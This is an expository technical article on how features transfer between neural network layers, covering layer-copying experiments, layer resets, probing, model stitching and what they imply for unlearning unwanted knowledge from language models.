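# Feature transfer across neural network layers and the modular editing of language models

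## Features, layers and modules: what the question asks

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as an image or a stretch of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. It has a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the outputs on a large set of examples are close to the correct ones. Nobody assigns roles to particular weights. Any specialisation within the network develops during training, and researchers have to find it afterwards by experiment.

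That division of labour matters for two practical purposes. An engineer may want to reuse part of a network trained for another task. Or a developer may want to remove unwanted knowledge or an unwanted ability from a model, such as detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens, without changing anything else. Both purposes seem to require a "modular" network, one whose parts do distinct work and depend little on one another. But it helps to distinguish the two purposes from the start, because the parts that are best for reuse can be the worst for removal.

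### Layers and the transformer

A network computes in layers of units, also called neurons. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. A unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The units' outputs are the layer's activations. A layer with *d* units has *d* activations, which together form a vector in *d*-dimensional space.

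Most modern language models use a layered design called the transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, which then runs through the whole model as that token's residual stream. Each layer contains two kinds of block. The attention block consists of several heads, which move information from one token's stream to another's. The feed-forward block, usually called the MLP (for multi-layer perceptron), works on each token separately: it expands the vector into a larger number of hidden units, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks the result back to the original size. If *x* is the stream on entry to a layer, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

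x′ = x + Attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

and x″ goes on to the next layer.

The plus signs mean that each block adds to the stream rather than replacing it, so at any depth the stream equals the original token vector plus the output of every earlier block. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and what one block adds stays there unless a later block cancels it, so any layer can use the output of any earlier one. Many units have to share the stream's dimensions. Each MLP block typically has four times as many units as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the units that have added to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about a hundred to one.

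### Features

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents in its activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, requires that a feature's activation predict the presence of some concept and that changing the activation change the model's behaviour to match. Much of the work on language models assumes that a feature is a direction in activation space. The length of the activation vector along that direction then measures how strongly the feature is present. Barez and colleagues regard this as a useful approximation with known exceptions. Researchers also use the term loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds it applied to single neurons, to directions and to the nodes of circuits (sets of connected parts that together produce a behaviour).

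Directions became popular because single units are often hard to interpret, with many responding to several seemingly unrelated concepts. One proposed explanation for such units is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. This remains a hypothesis for large language models, since such units can also arise in other ways.

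A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network trained to separate such directions. It approximates an activation vector *h* as a sum, h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where the *d*s come from a learned dictionary with more entries than *h* has dimensions. A penalty during training keeps most of the *z*s at zero. Ideally each entry stands for one recognisable concept, but real dictionaries also contain duplicates and entries that never become active.

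The difference between general and specific features is clearest in image classifiers. Their first layer nearly always learns to detect edges (with Gabor filters) and blobs of colour, whatever the dataset and for almost any training task. Each unit in the last layer represents a single class, such as "tabby cat". In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) call the first-layer features general and the last-layer features specific. They define the generality of features learned on task A as the extent to which those features can be used for another task B. Generality is therefore a matter of degree and depends on the two tasks. A cat-fur detector, for example, transfers fairly well between recognising lynxes and recognising lions, but is of little use for telling lorries from buses.

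### Three senses of transfer

In its oldest and most common sense, transfer means using features learned on one task for another. Researchers train a base network on the first task, copy its first few layers into a new network, and train the remaining layers on the new task. Yosinski and colleagues varied the number of copied layers to see where features stop being general.

The question in model-to-model transfer is whether separately trained networks learn the same thing. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak claim, that models converge on similar algorithms even where they encode them differently, from a strong claim, that their representations also converge. They find the weak claim better supported and note that recent studies have found the evidence for the strong claim fragile.

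Features can also transfer from one depth to another inside a single model. Because every block adds to the same stream, a direction that marks French text after layer 10 may still mark it after layer 20, where other blocks can use it. But the blocks in between may cancel it or re-encode the information along another direction. Transfer in one of these senses is weak evidence of transfer in the others. For example, a network's third layer could work well as the start of a new classifier but be useless at position twelve of the original network.

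### Transferable, interchangeable, separable

Three properties of a network's parts are easy to confuse. A part is *transferable* if it is useful elsewhere, typically with new layers trained around it. It is *interchangeable* with another part if swapping the two leaves the network working. It is *separable* if removing it removes some ability without harming the rest.

A layer can be useful in its own network and still fail in another that computes the same function. Applying the same rotation to every vector in a transformer's residual stream, and adjusting every matrix that takes input from the stream or adds to it to compensate, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, as Elhage and colleagues point out. Yet a layer moved from the original into the rotated copy would take its input along the wrong directions and produce useless output. Undoing the rotation before the layer and reapplying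 it afterwards would completely repair the swap. A failed swap may therefore mean only that the two networks use different coordinates. It can also reflect co-adaptation, the dependence between neighbouring layers that were trained together.

A network can also keep functions separable without reusing its parts. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, distinguish two properties that a modular network ought to have: different parts for very different functions, and the same part wherever the same function recurs. In one experiment they trained small networks to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each. One adder would have been enough for both, but the networks learned the operation twice, in weights that barely overlapped. Removing the weights that the first sum needed cut accuracy on that sum from 100% to 20% in a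 feed-forward network and to 2% in a recurrent one (a network that processes its input over several steps). Accuracy on the other sum stayed at 94% and 100% respectively. The sums were cleanly separable only because the networks did not use the same adder for both.

### A layer with ten units

Suppose a hidden layer has ten units. Task A relies on units 1 to 6 and task B on units 4 to 10, so they share units 4, 5 and 6. Someone wants to remove the network's ability to do task A without harming its ability to do task B.

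Removing every unit that A uses, units 1 to 6, eliminates A but also removes three of B's seven units. Removing only the units that A does not share, units 1 to 3, leaves B intact, but A keeps three of its six units. No choice of units does better on both counts, because any shared unit that is kept still serves A, and removing it damages B.

Suppose we add a task C, for which units 4, 5 and 6 are useful. These units are natural candidates for transfer because they already serve two purposes, but they are also the ones that block clean removal. Sharing is not a defect in itself. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) links such overlap to the ability to carry arithmetic from one notation to another, and cites earlier work that found a single circuit for digits and Spanish number words.

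Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, divided real language models in much the same way. For pairs drawn from six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions, they split the parts that matter into a shared core, a set that only task A uses and a set that only task B uses. When the parts were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, the overlap was large. Under one method of scoring importance, two tasks' sets had on average 56% of their combined members in common (compared with 30% in the ten-unit layer), and switching off a task's own set hurt it only 0.7 percentage points more than switching off another task's. Single MLP neurons were more specific to a task. Only closely related tasks overlapped much, and switching off a task's own neurons hurt it far more than switching off another task's. But it is harder to say which neurons a task consistently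 uses, since those that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of the important neurons in a typical example.

The toy case makes two simplifications that matter later. It treats every unit as contributing equally to an ability, although half the units might support nearly all of a task or none of it. It also assumes that an edit removes whole units. Suppose two units have activations *p* and *q*, and task A needs only the sum p + q while task B needs only the difference p − q. Both tasks use both units, so counting shared units, as in the ten-unit case, would make the tasks look completely entangled. But an edit can subtract the average of *p* and *q* from each activation. The new sum is zero, which destroys A, but the difference is still p − q, so B is unaffected.

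Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for such hidden separations. They used a test from neuroscience called double dissociation, in which damage to one part must impair A and spare B, and damage to another part must do the reverse. In small recurrent networks with one common type of unit, their score for this pattern was 0.00 when they removed individual units, 0.37 when they first rotated the activation space, and 0.47 when they allowed a more general linear map. They report that syntax and meaning also lie in separable subspaces in pretrained language models, but there they tested whether each subspace retrieves the right kind of similar sentence, which is weaker evidence than removal. Shared units may be harmless if the tasks use different directions, but if both tasks need the same direction, no change of coordinates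 will separate them.

### What removal would have to achieve

Unlearning is the attempt to remove knowledge or abilities from a trained model. Researchers specify a *forget set*, which contains examples of what to remove, and a *retain set*, which contains examples of what to keep. *LACUNA* (2026), a testbed for unlearning methods, lists three criteria. The model's output on forget prompts should differ substantially from the unwanted answer, this effect should extend to paraphrases not used during unlearning, and the output on retain prompts should change little.

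The retain criterion is hard to check. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, observe that a model should keep every fact outside the target, which is far more than any test can list. The result also depends on which examples are tested. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), in *BLUR*, found that existing benchmarks paired forget and retain sets on very different subjects, which made unlearning methods look better than they were. The methods performed significantly worse when the two sets overlapped. For a method that removes virology, keeping ordinary cell biology intact is a harder test than keeping poetry intact.

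A model can meet all these criteria and still contain the knowledge in a form that its usual outputs do not reveal. A further requirement is therefore that the knowledge should not return quickly with more training. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) includes this in its definition of success, which uses the highest performance the model recovers when trained briefly on the forget set after removal, at several learning rates. Any capable model can learn a subject from scratch, so "quickly" needs a baseline, and the natural one is a model that never saw the material. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) applies the same standard to unlearning as a whole, which should ideally produce a model indistinguishable from one trained from scratch without the forget data. That standard suits privacy cases, where the aim is to erase the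 influence of particular documents. It suits abilities less well, because an ability may depend on material scattered through the training data, and leaving out one set of documents might not prevent the model from acquiring it.

By this measure the cautious option in the ten-unit layer looks worse than before, because three of A's units are still in place and further training would probably need to rebuild only the other three.

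### The hope and the doubt

If a language model had sufficiently distinct parts, a developer could remove one body of knowledge or correct one behaviour without retraining the whole model or causing side effects elsewhere. There is some evidence of such parts. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six models with 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they identified the 0.1% of MLP neurons that mattered most. Tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, and tasks from different domains shared 3.0%. Disrupting one task's neurons lowered accuracy on other tasks in its domain by 25.9%, compared with 2.5% on tasks outside it. Nobody had designed the models to divide this way. However, the domains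 are very broad, and the knowledge most closely related to what a developer wants to remove is usually in the same domain, where the overlap is greatest.

The main doubt concerns those neighbours. A model that represents dangerous biology probably does so largely with the features it uses for biology in general, and such features are useful because they serve many purposes. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) ran a controlled test of this concern in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six small models on Wikipedia and used a form of gradient routing to separate biology from other subjects to different degrees. Gradient routing restricts what a model learns from chosen data to chosen weights. They then applied the same three unlearning methods to every model. Under two of the methods, the models with the best-separated biology lost about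 a quarter as much performance on the retained text as the most entangled model did, for the same amount of forgetting. Under the third, the most entangled model lost only 1.3 times as much as they did, and the error margins overlapped. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the change in training may have altered other properties of the models. The models also have only 254 million weights each, roughly a hundredth as many as the smallest model that Han and colleagues examined.

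## Copying trained layers into a new network

By 2014 engineers often reused the lower layers of one image classifier in another, but as far as Yosinski and colleagues knew, nobody had carefully measured, layer by layer, how well this works. They randomly divided the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, into two sets of 500, A and B, with about 645,000 images each, and trained an eight-layer convolutional network on each set. (A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image.) For each *n* from 1 to 7, they copied the first *n* layers of a trained network into a new one, filled the remaining layers with random weights and trained the new network on B.

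During this second round of training the copied layers can stay frozen, so that their weights do not change, or they can learn along with the rest, which is called fine-tuning. Since the copied layers can come from either A or B, there are four kinds of network for each *n*:

| Network | Source of the first *n* layers | Copied layers during training on B |
|---|---|---|
| AnB | network trained on A | frozen |
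| BnB | network trained on B | frozen |
| AnB+ | network trained on A | fine-tuned |
| BnB+ | network trained on B | fine-tuned |

### Two ways for a copied layer to fail

The AnB networks test whether features transfer from A to B. If the network with three copied layers, A3B, classifies B's images as well as a network trained on B from the start, then the first three layers learned on A are general with respect to B. If it does worse, the third layer's features may be specific to A, or separating layers 3 and 4 may have broken their co-adaptation, since layer 3 can no longer adjust to the new layer 4.

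BnB exists to separate these explanations. Its copied layers come from the same task, so their features cannot be specific to the wrong one, and any loss must come from the cut. The total loss then splits into two parts:

base − AnB = (base − BnB) + (BnB − AnB)

Here "base" is the accuracy of the original network on B. The first bracket measures the damage from broken co-adaptation and the second the damage from specificity, assuming the two effects are additive.

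A BnB network could always match the base network's accuracy, because the original upper layers would fit its frozen lower layers exactly. So if it falls short, the copied layers still carry all the information the task needs, but training has failed to find upper layers that use it as well as the original ones did.

The base networks ranked the correct class first for 62.5% of test images. BnB matched this accuracy when Yosinski and colleagues copied one or two layers. It did worse with three to six copied layers, and worst with four or five. It had nearly recovered by six, presumably because one or two upper layers are easy to relearn. When the copied layers could also learn (BnB+), the drop in accuracy disappeared.

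In the AnB networks, layers 1 and 2 transferred almost perfectly. Accuracy dropped slightly at layer 3 and more at layers 4 to 7. Most of the loss at layers 3, 4 and 5 also appeared in the BnB control networks, so broken co-adaptation was the main cause there. At layers 6 and 7, accuracy had recovered in BnB but not in AnB, which suggests that the features in those layers were specific to the original task. Without the control, the whole decline would have seemed to come from features becoming steadily more specific from layer 3 upwards.

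The fine-tuned transfer networks, AnB+, beat networks trained only on B by an average of 1.6% over all seven values of *n* and 2.1% for layers 5 to 7. The extra round of training in AnB+ does not fully explain this gain, because AnB+ also beat BnB+, which trains for just as long, by 1.4% and 1.7% respectively. Each network took nine and a half days to train, so there were few runs for each *n*, and Yosinski and colleagues therefore report the gains as averages over several layers.

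### Distant tasks and random weights

A random split makes A and B similar. ImageNet has 13 classes of cats, for example, from tabbies to cheetahs, and each half receives six or seven on average. For a harder test, Yosinski and colleagues put 551 classes of man-made things in one set and 449 classes of natural things in the other. When they copied and froze layers 1 through 7, accuracy fell 25% below the base level, compared with 8% for the random split. The gap between the two splits widened as they copied more layers.

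They also tried lower layers with random, untrained weights. Accuracy fell quickly with one or two random layers and was near chance with three or more. Features learned on a distant task are therefore much better than random ones. Jarrett and colleagues had reported in 2009 that random filters worked almost as well as learned ones, but they used networks of two or three layers and a much smaller dataset. The near-chance results may exaggerate the difference, since training failed to converge with three random layers and might have succeeded with other settings.

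### A cheaper measure of generality

The copying test is slow, and it compares only two tasks at a time. Magill, Qureshi and de Haan (2018) proposed a faster test in *Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations*. They reasoned that if a layer is general across a family of tasks, networks trained separately on those tasks should learn similar versions of it. They measured similarity with singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), which finds the directions along which the activations of two layers correlate most strongly. They took the sum of these correlations as the similarity. Because SVCCA searches for matching directions, two layers that differ only by a rotation of their coordinates still count as similar.

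Their networks had four hidden layers and learned the electric potential that a small patch of charge produces inside a square with grounded edges. Moving the patch sideways creates a new task, so the distance between two tasks is just a number, Δ. Let ρ(Δ) be the average similarity between the same layer in two networks whose patches are Δ apart. The layer's specificity is then the average over Δ of

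|ρ(0) − ρ(Δ)| / ρ(0)

The term ρ(0) compares networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights. Like the BnB control, it captures differences unrelated to the task.

By this measure the first layer was the most general, and the second was nearly as general except in very wide networks. The third was specific in narrow networks and fairly general in wider ones, and the fourth was specific at nearly all widths. Magill and colleagues then ran the copying test at four of the widths. They divided the error after transfer by the error of the same-task control, so a perfectly general layer would score 1. The first two layers scored about 5, which counted as general within the margin of error, and the fourth scored about 100,000. The third layer's score fell from 64 to 18 as the network widened from 8 units per layer to 16, while its SVCCA specificity fell from about 5% to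 2%. Once the original networks were trained, computing the similarity scores took about 15 minutes, while the copying test took hundreds of hours.

The agreement is encouraging but comes from very small networks and closely related tasks. Elsewhere, similarity might not predict usefulness, since a borrowed layer could serve a new task well without resembling anything the network would have learned by itself. Contrary to one of the 2014 results, fine-tuned transfer brought no extra benefit in these networks.

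### Features or a good starting point?

The extra accuracy of AnB+ was surprising because the effect of the first task persisted through a full second round of training. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) examined what the copied weights contribute. They took networks pretrained on ImageNet, fine-tuned them to classify photographs, clip art, chest X-rays and quick line drawings, and compared them with networks of the same design that started from random weights. Pretraining helped in all four cases, most of all with photographs. Since it helped even with X-rays, which look very different from ordinary photographs, the reuse of visual features did not seem to be the whole explanation.

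To separate the possible causes, Neyshabur and colleagues cut the target images into square blocks and shuffled them. Shuffling small blocks destroys shapes and other visual structure but leaves the pixel values unchanged, and single-pixel blocks preserve only the overall distribution of colours. For photographs and clip art, the pretrained networks' advantage in accuracy shrank as the blocks got smaller, as expected if the networks were reusing features. For line drawings it showed no such trend. Pretrained networks also kept learning at roughly the same speed at every block size, whereas networks with random starting weights slowed down drastically as the blocks shrank. Some of the benefit of copied weights therefore does not depend on recognisable features. The weights are also a good starting point for training, which the researchers attribute to low-level statistics of the data.

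They also found that networks with the same pretrained starting weights end up close together. Given two sets of final weights, Θ₁ and Θ₂, they tested the mixtures

Θ(λ) = (1 − λ)Θ₁ + λΘ₂, for λ between 0 and 1

Performance generally held up all along this line between two fine-tuned networks. Between two networks trained from random weights, it fell sharply partway along the line, even when both had started from the same random weights. The fine-tuned networks also had more similar features. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, an early stage of two networks fine-tuned on X-rays scored 0.82, while the same stage of two networks trained from random weights scored 0.009. In a late stage, the scores were 0.16 and 0.04. Networks that share a pretrained ancestor seem to keep largely the same coordinates, at least in their earlier layers, so exchanging layers between them should be easier than between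 networks with separate origins.

The same experiments supported the earlier view that lower layers are general and upper layers are specific. Neyshabur and colleagues moved the weights of one part of the network back towards their starting values, added noise and measured how much of this change the network could tolerate. It generally tolerated less change in parts nearer the output. In the X-ray networks, however, the first part was also sensitive, so sensitivity did not simply increase with depth.

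### Resetting one layer at a time

In the copying test, the layers above the cut are retrained, so the result reveals little about how much the original network depended on a given layer. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, tested this dependence without retraining. They reset one layer of a trained image classifier to the random weights it had before training, then measured the error. In a second version, they gave the layer new random weights. They call a layer "critical" if the reset ruins the network's performance and "ambient" if it makes almost no difference.

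The simplest network in the study had three hidden layers of 256 units and classified handwritten digits. Replacing any layer's trained weights with new random ones reduced the network to guessing. Resetting a layer to the random weights it had before training was ruinous only for the first layer and had little effect for later ones. Apparently the rest of the network had adapted to the later layers' initial weights, and training had changed those weights in few ways that mattered. How far a layer's weights moved during training did not predict whether resetting it would do serious harm. Resets did less damage in wider networks and more in networks trained on a harder dataset.

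In deeper plain networks, the lower layers were again critical and the upper ones ambient. In residual networks, whose blocks add their output to a running signal much as transformer blocks add to the residual stream, the critical layers were spread over the whole depth. Most single blocks mattered little, however. In a 152-layer residual network trained on ImageNet, resetting one block raised the error from 31.74% to 32.42% on average. In a 50-layer network the increase was larger, from 34.74% to 38.54%. These averages exclude the first block of each stage, where the signal changes size and the network cannot pass it on unaltered.

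Zhang and colleagues found that a deep network performed poorly when they reset all its apparently ambient layers at once, even though each could be reset alone with little effect. They could reset up to about half of them without serious harm by choosing the layers carefully, for example by taking every other block. A small effect from a single reset is therefore weak evidence that a layer is idle, because the remaining layers may be able to compensate for one missing block but not for many.

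### Frozen language models

The earlier experiments all used images or physics problems. Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, applied the frozen version of the design to language models. They froze six pretrained models and trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to perform a task from each layer's activations alone. The seventeen tasks included labelling parts of speech, finding names and detecting grammatical errors. The design resembles AnB with a single new layer on top.

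In the two versions of ELMo built from long short-term memory (LSTM) layers, a recurrent design common before transformers, the first layer transferred best on almost every task. In the transformers, no single layer was best for every task, and the most useful one was usually near the middle. To measure specificity directly, Liu and colleagues also retrained the ELMo models' original word predictor on each layer separately. In the LSTM versions, higher layers predicted words better and transferred worse, much as in the image classifiers. In the transformer version, the top layer predicted words best, but prediction did not improve steadily from each layer to the next.

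The similarity of the tasks mattered here too. Liu and colleagues trained the same LSTM design on twelve different tasks using the same text. Predicting neighbouring words gave the most useful features on average, but training on a closely related task was often better for a particular target task. The amount of text made a larger difference than the choice of training task. Training the word predictor on a far larger collection raised the average score of its first layer from 66 to 79.

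A layer can get a low probe score even when it contains the relevant features. On detecting grammatical errors, a linear probe scored 29 on ELMo's activations and a probe with one hidden layer scored 47, so the activations contained information that the linear probe could not read. Liu and colleagues had no equivalent of the BnB control, so their layer scores reflect both what a layer represents and how easily a simple classifier can use it.

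### Partly resetting BERT

Engineers usually fine-tune a language model rather than freeze it. In *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models* (2020), Tamkin, Singh and colleagues tested that case with BERT, a 12-layer transformer that Google released in 2018. They kept the weights of the first *k* layers, randomized the weights of the others and then fine-tuned the whole network. This is close to AnB+, with *k* in place of *n*. The three target tasks were judging whether a film review is positive, whether a paragraph answers a question and whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable.

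Probes predicted the results poorly. Probes on BERT's first six layers performed near chance on all three tasks, yet keeping those layers and resetting the rest gave large gains over a fully reset network. A layer can thus help a network learn a task even if a linear probe on its frozen activations performs near chance. Tamkin and colleagues distinguish the transferability of representations, which probes measure, from that of parameters, which matters in fine-tuning.

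Even for one model and one task, a layer's transferability also depended on the amount of new training data. With 50,000 examples, the early layers provided most of the benefit, perhaps because the network had enough data to learn substitutes for the later ones. With 500 examples, the network relied more on the middle and later layers, and the results were closer to the probe scores.

With the data fixed at 5,000 examples and three consecutive layers reset at a time, the important layers differed between tasks. For question answering, nearly all the benefit came from the first four layers. Performance on film reviews fell most when middle layers were reset, while the damage to grammatical acceptability was more evenly spread across layers. Resetting a single layer made little difference after fine-tuning, except for the first layer on the grammatical acceptability task.

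Tamkin and colleagues also kept all twelve trained layers but shuffled their order before fine-tuning. On average, the shuffled models did little better than models with random weights. The trained weights are evidently of little use when the layers are out of order. The 2014 experiments had found co-adaptation by cutting the network at a single point, whereas shuffling disrupted the whole stack.

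### Freezing and moving layers in recent models

BERT-Base has 110 million weights, very few by current standards. Researchers now often test layers in larger models by freezing most of the network. One such test appears in *DiaBlo* (2025), which introduces a fine-tuning method that updates only certain blocks within each weight matrix. The test used Llama 3, an open model from Meta, in its version with 8 billion weights and 32 layers. Only eight consecutive layers could learn at a time, and the target was a set of school mathematics problems:

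| Layers that could learn | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0–7 | 60.67% |
| 8–15 | 58.92% |
| 16–23 | 40.47% |
| 24–31 | 31.63% |

The classic method for image classifiers, freezing the lower layers and retraining the upper ones, gave the worst result in this model. One possible reason is that changing an early layer can affect every later layer, whereas changing the last few layers can only rearrange what has already been computed.

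How well the trainable part can use the frozen part matters at least as much as depth. *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026) describes training several speech recognition models on new languages with one half frozen, either the encoder, which processes the sound, or the decoder, which writes the text. Qwen3-ASR, whose decoder can draw on the whole recording, reached an error score of 18.2 with everything learning, 21.0 with the encoder frozen and 19.6 with the decoder frozen. w2v-BERT had only a new linear layer on top of its frozen encoder, and its error stayed at 77.6. A frozen encoder can therefore look almost fully transferable or nearly useless, depending on what is on top of it.

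The distance between tasks also matters. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports that the best layer to probe is closer to the input when the new data differ more from the pretraining data. This fits the results from the man-made and natural split, where dissimilarity between tasks hurt the transfer of upper layers most.

Co-adaptation between layers still occurs. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) studies models that normally learn by filling in masked words. Temporarily training them to predict the next word instead improved their later performance. Freezing layers 0 to 7 during this switch lowered the F1 score, a combined measure of precision and completeness, from 61.6% to 59.3%. Freezing layers 8 to 14 lowered it only to 61.2%, so the benefit depended on changes in the low layers. But copying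 the low layers from a next-word model into a masked-word model did not transfer the benefit. Without retraining, the combined model produced worse representations than either original, because its upper layers had adapted to different lower ones.

Middle layers may be easier to move. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), exchanging early or late layers between a base model and its fine-tuned version lowered performance, while exchanging middle layers sometimes improved it slightly. *Neural Organ Transplantation (NOT)* (2026) also takes its donor layers from the middle of a model, though they work best when inserted near the start of the recipient. The method also includes fine-tuning after insertion, which may correct mismatches between the inserted layers and the recipient's own.

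### Useful layers and removable layers

Copying tests measure whether a layer can be transferred. Removal requires a part that can be separated from the rest of the network, and the layers that transfer best tend to be poor candidates for removal, like the shared units in the ten-unit layer. *ADEPT* (2025) switched off one layer at a time in the Qwen3 family of language models and measured the increase in error on general text. Switching off the early layers increased error the most, and the effect declined with depth. In a similar test, *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) replaced one feed-forward block of a 12-layer GPT-2 model with random weights. Replacing the first block did by far the most damage.

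Importance also means different things before and after retraining. *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (2026) separates a layer's *necessity* (how much the pretrained model depends on it when running) from its *plasticity* (how much it changes during fine-tuning). The two can be concentrated at opposite ends of a network, so how much a layer changes in fine-tuning may not show how much the pretrained model depended on it.

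Retraining can hide the damage caused by removing a layer's contents. Resetting almost any single layer of BERT did little harm once the model had 5,000 examples to learn from. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that neighbouring layers held some of the same information, or that they helpfully constrained what the reset layer could learn. Either would make layers easier to reuse, but would be a problem for anyone who wanted to remove that layer's contents permanently.

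Resetting a layer without retraining avoids this difficulty, but Zhang and colleagues recorded only one overall error rate for each reset, so these tests do not compare the effects on different abilities. A classifier that could no longer recognize any kind of cat but still recognized every kind of vehicle could have the same error rate as one that became slightly worse at everything.

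## Joining two networks with a learned map

Model stitching tests whether a network that has already finished training can use another network's activations. Copying tests cannot show this because they train new upper layers around the borrowed ones. Stitching instead connects the first layers of one trained network to the last layers of another and trains only a small map between them. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method in 2015, when they found that certain early layers of a network trained to recognise places were compatible with AlexNet, an object classifier. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) and *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) later turned it into a general way of comparing networks.

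### How a stitch works

Call the two trained networks *f* and *g*. Write f≤i for the first *i* layers of *f*, and g>j for the layers of *g* after layer *j*. The procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze all the weights of both networks.
2. Run an input *x* through the first *i* layers of *f* to get the activations f≤i(x).
3. Apply an affine map, T(h) = Wh + c, which multiplies the activation vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector.
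4. Feed the result to *g* as if it were the output of layer *j*, so that the joined network computes g>j(T(f≤i(x))).
5. Train only *W* and *c*, then compare the joined network's loss on test data with the loss of *g* by itself.

Bansal and colleagues call the difference between the two losses the stitching penalty. The same map applies at every image position in a convolutional network and to every token in a transformer.

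Without a map, the test would nearly always fail, because even two language models of the same width and depth use different coordinates (*NinaXander*, 2026). An affine map can correct for the difference, as in the earlier example of the rotated transformer.

The map also has to be simple, since a powerful one could learn the task by itself. To check for this, Bansal and colleagues stitched a network with random weights into a trained one. The penalty was high, especially at later layers, so the map could not make up for an untrained sender. When they fine-tuned all the layers above the join, the results could look the same whether the sender was trained or random.

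There are two main ways to train the map *T*. *Task loss matching* adjusts *T* to make the joined network give the correct answers, or the same answers as *g*. *Direct matching* instead brings T(f≤i(x)) as close as possible to g≤j(x), the activations that *g* produces for the same input. For an affine map, direct matching is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution.

In the first results with task loss matching, Bansal and colleagues joined image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. They could do this at every layer with at most about 3% more error. The increase was at most about 5% when one network had learned from labelled images and the other from unlabelled ones. Layers from networks with more training data, more training time or greater width improved weaker receivers. Bansal and colleagues concluded that successful networks tend to learn similar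 representations. Csiszárik and colleagues found much the same in three designs of convolutional network, where their worst task-loss stitch kept 80% of the receiver's accuracy. Direct matching did well at many layers, but accuracy collapsed at several others.

### Scores that compare activations only

A cheaper approach is to compare the activations of two layers without joining the networks. The most common score is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). Both networks process the same *n* inputs. The matrix *X* has one row per input and one column per unit of the first layer, and *Y* does the same for the second layer. After subtracting each column's mean,

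CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of *M*. In effect, CKA measures how similar each pair of inputs looks to the first layer, does the same for the second, and checks whether the two patterns agree. The score runs from 0 to 1, and rotating or uniformly rescaling either set of activations does not change it.

SVCCA, which Magill and colleagues used on their physics networks, ignores unequal stretching as well as rotation. But it first discards the directions in which the activations vary least, then looks for correlated directions among the rest, and a direction with little variance can still carry important information. Csiszárik and colleagues found evidence of this when they limited stitching maps to a few dimensions. Maps trained on the task loss did clearly better than maps that kept the directions with the most variance.

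Neither score takes into account what the rest of the network does with the activations. Csiszárik and colleagues stitched a classifier to itself and trained the map to keep accuracy high while lowering CKA. Accuracy stayed essentially the same while CKA fell below 0.7, compared with an average of 0.92 for stitches between separately trained networks of a similar type. In a simpler example from Bansal and colleagues, adding 1,000 units with random activations to a layer would lower its CKA with other layers, but a stitching map could ignore those units. The scores are also symmetric, so they can show that two layers differ but not that one is better.

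Stitching has the opposite limitation. Its result depends only on the aspects of the activations that the receiver's remaining layers use for the chosen task, so it can change with the task.

### Stitching language models

Most early stitching experiments used image classifiers. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, applied the method to pairs of language models from the same family, with one model larger than the other. They trained two maps at once, T↑ from the smaller model's residual stream to the larger model's and T↓ in the other direction. If h_A and h_B are the two models' activations for the same token, the maps minimise

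|T↑(h_A) − h_B|² + |T↓(h_B) − h_A|² + α|T↓(T↑(h_A)) − h_A|² + α|T↑(T↓(h_B)) − h_B|²

The first two terms are direct matching. The other two penalise the maps for failing to undo each other, and α sets the strength of that penalty. Chen and colleagues set α to 1. They avoided task loss matching because backpropagating through the upper half of each model takes a lot of compute. To choose where to join the models, they fixed a layer in the smaller one and picked the layer in the larger one with the highest SVCCA score.

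They then measured how well each joined model predicted the next word of ordinary web text. Lower losses are better:

| Models (small, large) | Small alone | Large alone | Small into large | Large into small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M, 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small, medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
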